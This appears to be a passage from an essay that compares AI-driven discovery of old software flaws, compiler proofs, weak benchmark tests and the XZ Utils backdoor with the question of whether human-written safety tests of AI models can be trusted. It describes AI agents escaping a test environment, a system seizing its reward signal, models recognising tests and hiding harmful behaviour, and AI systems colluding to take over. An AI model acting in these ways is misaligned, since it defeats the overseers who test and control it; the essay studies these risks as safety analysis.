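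Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that a proper measurement would have to account for the searchers' effort and skill, which vulnerability reports do not record. The results of 2026 show how much effort and skill matter. The flaw that Anthropic's agent found in OpenBSD dates from 1998, so it was there for nearly all of the years in which Ozment and Schechter saw reports decline. Firefox had also seemed to be getting safer until 2020, but in April 2026 it received fixes for 271 flaws that a single model had identified.

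The declines were real, but they reflected only the flaws that people and fuzzers of the time could find. In the two-searcher model, the rate of discovery also falls almost to zero, then jumps when the second searcher arrives.

Security experts disagree about whether the surge of 2026 will pass. According to Lbath and colleagues, those who expect it to pass are assuming that vulnerabilities are "sparse" rather than "plentiful", in the security writer Bruce Schneier's terms. Others argue that fixing flaws one by one will never catch up. The public records for 2026 show no sign so far that flaws are running out.

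This is weak evidence that flaws are plentiful, because the searchers have changed. Each new model may find flaws that earlier models could not, before developers have fixed those the last one found, so the total can keep rising even if the supply is limited. A better test would be to run one model repeatedly on a single version of a program, with the same budget each time, and remove the flaws it finds after each run. If the number of new flaws fell quickly, that model would be running out of flaws it could find. Stronger models could then repeat the test on what was left. If each found fewer serious flaws than the one before, that would be better evidence that the program itself was running out of them.

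### Proof instead of search

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by proving that a certain kind of flaw is absent. A fuzzer that runs without a crash has checked only the inputs it tried, but if a verifier, a tool that checks such proofs, finishes without finding a counterexample, the result holds for every input the proof covers.

Suppose the echo server's programmer had to prove that the function never copies characters from beyond the end of the note. The proof would fail at the copying line, because nothing in the function guarantees that `n` is no larger than the number of characters that arrived. That failure would expose the flaw even if nobody had thought of a client that gives a false length.

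Some of the best evidence on how well proofs work comes from compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs. Each program is valid and has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when built with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested compilers including GCC and LLVM, which developers use to build much of the world's software. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly.

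One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith first found errors in the part that the proof did not yet cover. This function is an example:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, both greater than −1, so the function should always return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0 because the compiler treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into the largest value that fits. The researchers found six errors like this one in the unproved part of CompCert. Its main developer then extended the proof to cover the rules for converting between types of number.

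After that, the researchers tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no program that it translated incorrectly. They found such programs for every other compiler they tested.

This clean result is stronger evidence than most, because the same fuzzer had found wrong translations in every other compiler it tested, and the proof explains why it found none here. CompCert's task is somewhat simpler, though, since it attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer opportunities for error.

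The proof also depended on its description of the processor. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The description had left out this limit, so the proof, though valid, did not rule out such instructions. The assembler, the next tool in the process, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did not lead to a wrong program.

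Other proofs have left more dangerous gaps. Böhme mentions that in July 2017 a thief stole $31 million from users of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, by exploiting a flaw in a program that implemented a protocol. The protocol's cryptography had a formal proof, but the proof covered the design rather than the program.

Language models now make proofs easier to produce. Lbath and colleagues cite one company's report of proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. These proofs rule out crashes only for inputs up to a certain size, so they could miss a flaw that needs a very large input, like the one in libxml2. A proof that the notes server never crashes also would not rule out its returning a note to the wrong person. To rule out that flaw, somebody would first have to write down that only the author of a note may read it.

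## What follows for tests of AI systems written by people?

Before releasing an AI model, its developer tests it, for example by asking it for help with a crime or by giving it a task on which it could easily cheat. People write many of these tests, and some writers on AI risk think the history of software gives us a reason to distrust a pass. Put together from several texts, their argument runs as follows:

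1. Careful people reviewed and tested important programs for years, and stronger searchers then found serious flaws in them.
2. People also write the tests for AI systems.
3. A system more capable than its testers may find options that they did not imagine.
4. With some AI systems, a single failure could be irreversible.
5. Passing tests that people wrote is therefore too weak a reason to let such a system into a position where it could cause that failure.

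### Where the argument comes from

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the difference between random and intelligent search. The professional imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10<sup>2,400</sup> different inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of these make the program do something its designer did not intend. A random search would need about 10<sup>2,300</sup> tries to hit one, and even at a billion tries a second it would not succeed before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one quickly. FFmpeg's slice-counting flaw is a real example.

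According to the dialogue, the danger comes from the search itself, whether or not the searcher is hostile. Anything that searches hard enough for a particular outcome may reach states "that you yourself failed to imagine".

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article by Yudkowsky and others, applies this to AI. If the developers succeed, their system won't be an adversary, but the article calls this "a large 'if'". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a system that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Hutter had overlooked this option, even though a system that took it would be working as designed. Lbath and colleagues describe a real case from July 2026,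 in which OpenAI's agents used an unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, which the testers had not planned for.

The possibility of an irreversible failure is usually discussed under the name "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people will have to align a very powerful AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend, on the first critical try and without well-tested methods. He does not think the problem would be impossible with 100 years and unlimited retries. A forum post, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, notes that programs very rarely work on the first test. In *Security Mindset*, a security professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000 draws lessons for AI from software failures, including that neither security nor alignment happens by accident.

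The discoveries of 2026 gave these writers a much better example. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) told listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast that Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and that three problems prevent us from taking its good results on alignment tests at face value. These are separate claims. A model that can find flaws in other people's code might be able to find gaps in the tests it is given, but that doesn't show it would look for or use them.

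In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called Anthropic's published examples a "highlight reel", because nobody outside the company knew how often the model had raised false alarms. Outside firms have since confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, so the claim that stronger searchers found flaws in old code is now well supported. But the record partly reflects a lack of attention. The network code in EDK II had apparently had few careful readings, so its 18-year-old flaw is weak evidence of what careful testers miss. The argument about AI needs cases in which people tested something carefully and still accepted what they should have rejected.

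### Programming benchmarks that accepted wrong answers

Programming benchmarks, which are standard sets of coding tasks for comparing AI models, provide many such cases. They usually use hand-written tests to decide whether a model's code is correct. Researchers can check those tests by writing stronger ones and counting how many previously accepted answers fail them.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks with about ten tests each. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs, mutated these much as a fuzzer would, and compared each answer with that of a reference solution. With 80 times as many tests, the largest fall in a model's pass rate was between 19.3 and 28.9 per cent, depending on how many attempts were counted. One task asked for the elements that two lists have in common,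 in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly but then moved them into a structure that does not preserve order. It passed all the original tests, presumably because the lists in them were short and happened to come out in order. The study also found errors in some of the reference solutions.

SWE-bench is a harder benchmark, based on real problems in Python projects. The model writes a patch, which must pass tests written by the project's own developers. OpenAI paid for an unusually careful check, in which 93 professional developers looked for unsuitable tests and unclear descriptions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that passed this check.

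The developers had mainly looked for tests that might reject good patches, and many of the remaining tests accepted bad ones. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write more tests and found 26 tasks whose tests were too weak. In this set and a smaller one, the benchmark had accepted 345 wrong patches, partly because a program had parsed many test results incorrectly.

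A stronger search found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had GPT-5 attack the tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for code that a patch affected but the existing tests did not run. It then wrote patches that were wrong on purpose but passed every test, and added tests to reject them. The team applied the new tests to 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests:

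| | Extra tests from UTBoost | Extra tests from SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where an accepted patch now failed | 10 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Accepted patches that now failed | 105 (1%) | 2,184 (20%) |
| Score of the top agent (originally 78.8%) | 77.8% | 62.2% |

The top agent fell to fifth place. Coverage was again a poor guide to what the tests could detect. GPT-5's initial tests exposed weaknesses in 190 tasks, and adding tests for the code that had not run raised the number only to 198. Using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

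These scores give a rough idea of how strongly a pass on the original tests indicated a correct patch. If the stronger tests are right, the top agent failed to solve 37.8 per cent of the tasks, and the original tests accepted its failed attempts on 16.6 per cent of all tasks. A failed attempt therefore had a 44 per cent chance of passing. If every correct patch passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 1/0.44, or only about 2.3.

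The stronger tests can also be wrong. In 53 tasks, they required details of the reference solution that another correct patch might lack. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand to find these cases, and corrected the tests. Even with those tasks excluded, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15 per cent. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be acceptable.

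One of the SWE-ABS examples is debatable for this reason. The task was to change how Django, a tool for building websites, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, and 25 patches failed when the password was a number. The reference solution handled this case, but the task description did not clearly ask for it.

The benchmarks are good evidence that hand-written tests can accept many wrong answers even after dozens of experts have checked the tests. The original tests were still useful, since about 80 per cent of the patches they accepted also passed the stronger tests. The benchmarks are less direct evidence about safety tests, because they measure whether code works and not what a model would do with power.

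### How a model differs from a program

A flaw in a program usually produces the same result whenever the program gets the same input under the same conditions, but a model may answer the same question differently on every run. One good answer is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to estimate how often the model gives a bad one. After 3,000 runs without a harmful answer, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If people then use the model a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. The estimate also holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions as the tester, and someone trying to get a harmful answer will not.

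Repairs to AI systems are also harder to check. The fix for the echo server is one line, and a reviewer can see that it works. A developer who retrains a model to remove one behaviour may change others without noticing, and nobody can read the model's billions of parameters as a reviewer reads code. The makers of ordinary software can also copy methods that have worked for decades, but a very novel system may need new ones, as a security expert points out in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the earlier dialogue.

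A more serious difference is that testers have no oracle for a model's intentions. A crash shows that a program has failed, and even a logic bug breaks a rule that somebody could write down, but no instrument detects bad intentions in a model. Testers can see that a model deleted a log file, for example, but the model might have been trying to hide something, or it might have misread an instruction or made an ordinary mistake.

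These differences weaken the comparison with software. Agents found so many flaws in 2026 partly because they could confirm a guess by making a program crash, so we can't use their record to estimate how many faults a stronger searcher would find in a model's behaviour. But the differences don't make a passed test more trustworthy, because a tester who can't recognise a failure will report a clean result whether or not the system is safe.

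### The XZ Utils backdoor

A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Accidental flaws, such as the missing length check in OpenSSL, are a poor comparison for this because nobody tried to hide them. The backdoor that somebody hid in XZ Utils is a better one.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used on most Linux systems. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years, mostly alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely.

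The attackers had prepared for each kind of search. They put the harmful code inside compressed files that looked like test data, which are normal in a compression project. The instructions that unpacked it were in the release archives but not in the public repository, so someone who carefully reviewed every change there would have missed them. The backdoor became active only in certain builds and only inside the real SSH server, and it stayed inactive if it detected some common debugging tools.

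In July 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ without a mechanism that chooses between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later relied on this mechanism. Jia Tan gave a plausible reason, that the mechanism conflicted with Address Sanitizer, and the OSS-Fuzz team accepted the change. The change may have made no difference, since OSS-Fuzz built XZ from the public repository, which lacked the instructions for unpacking the backdoor. But it shows how someone trusted to help with a test can weaken it through a request that looks like routine maintenance.

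Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance in March 2024. While measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, he noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd memory errors he had seen a few weeks before. He traced both problems to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, before the major distributions had put the new version into their stable releases.

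A program can also spoil its own test without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on automatic repair in which a program made patches for the PHP language, and the patched version of PHP then helped evaluate its own tests.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a harmful model can recognise the test and hide its behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would do serious harm if it could, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If a harmful model fails them nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance that the model is harmful to about 1 per cent. If a harmful model usually recognises the tests and fails only one time in ten, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9 per cent.

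The XZ case also gives some reason for hope. Hiding the backdoor took more than two years of work, and its side effects exposed it within five weeks of its release, while accidental flaws last about four years on average. But Freund found it by chance, and if he had been measuring something else, it might have reached far more servers. The case shows that people can hide a flaw from reviewers, tests and fuzzers at once, but not that AI systems will hide anything.

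### Does a missed failure allow a second try?

Software remains usable despite its flaws because developers fix them and keep working, as curl's maintainers did throughout 2026. If AI developers can do the same, weak tests are a tolerable problem.

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines the first critical try as the first time that an AI system, or a group of them, could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, our safety would depend on what the system chose to do rather than on limits to what it could do.

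Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes disaster likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because the chance is so small. People can learn from smaller failures, for instance by catching an AI system in a failed attempt to take power. They also sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in similar situations where less was at stake. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* similarly argues that engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times before they can trust it.

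The dispute is therefore largely about whether a safe test can resemble the dangerous situation closely enough. Arbital's article notes that an engineer needs only one design that stands, while a security designer needs one that withstands every possible attack, including those nobody has tried yet. Carlsmith says it is particularly important whether AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn their motives. If they do, a good result in a safe test may be weak evidence of how they would act when a harmful action could succeed.

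Some researchers expect developers to have enough chances to correct their mistakes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that people can catch and fix misalignment in early systems even if they can't prevent it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems remain. These are expert judgements, and no experiment has yet shown which is right.

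Developers could also rely less on the tests. Carlsmith recommends trying to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over, whatever its motives. Similarly, the MIRI dialogue advises storing passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, so they stay safe even if someone steals the file. For AI, it suggests a system that waits for an operator's approval before using a new ability. Such limits could have flaws too, but they don't require testers to imagine everything the system might do.

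### Can testers use AI searchers too?

Testers no longer have to rely on their own imagination. GPT-5 exposed weak tests in half of the tasks that 93 developers had checked, and a developer could use such a model to attack safety tests in the same way. Carlini and colleagues point out that people once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers became an important tool for defenders. They expect language models to become one too in the long run.

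If the tester's model is about as capable as the system under test, it can probably think of many of the same options. Unlike an attacker on the internet, the tester can also run the system thousands of times, return it to an earlier state, change one detail and see what happens. The tester may not even need the best available model. In SWE-ABS, GLM-4.7, a model that anyone can download, exposed weak tests in 31 of 50 tasks, the same number as GPT-5.

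Those researchers had reference solutions that showed what a correct patch should do, but none exists for how a very capable AI system should behave in every situation. An AI tester could produce thousands of worrying transcripts, and somebody would have to decide which showed a real fault. In software, according to Schneier on Security, independent researchers found that models that detect nearly every real bug also report convincing but false bugs in correct code.

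The reply also fails if the tester is much weaker than the system, which could happen whenever a developer trains a model stronger than any it already trusts. A weak tester may report nothing even though flaws remain, just as the fuzzer in the two-searcher model ran for years without finding the last five flaws. The developer could ask the new model to test itself, but then the tester and the system may share the same gaps. Wu and colleagues warn that when a model writes both a patch and its test, the test may repeat the misunderstanding that made the patch wrong. A developer that doubts the model's honesty also can't put much trust in the model's report on itself.

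Several AI systems could watch one another, but Carlsmith points out that they might be powerful enough to take over if they cooperated. He suggests limiting how they can communicate and relying partly on tools that are not agents and that people can check. He thinks this may work for systems only somewhat more capable than people, but doubts it would work for much more capable ones.

Even an equally capable searcher with a good oracle will probably miss something. Suppose a system has 20 dangerous behaviours and the tester's model has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. Curl's developers could accept such odds because they can usually fix a missed flaw in a later release, but the odds would be unacceptable if any of the 20 behaviours could cause irreversible harm.
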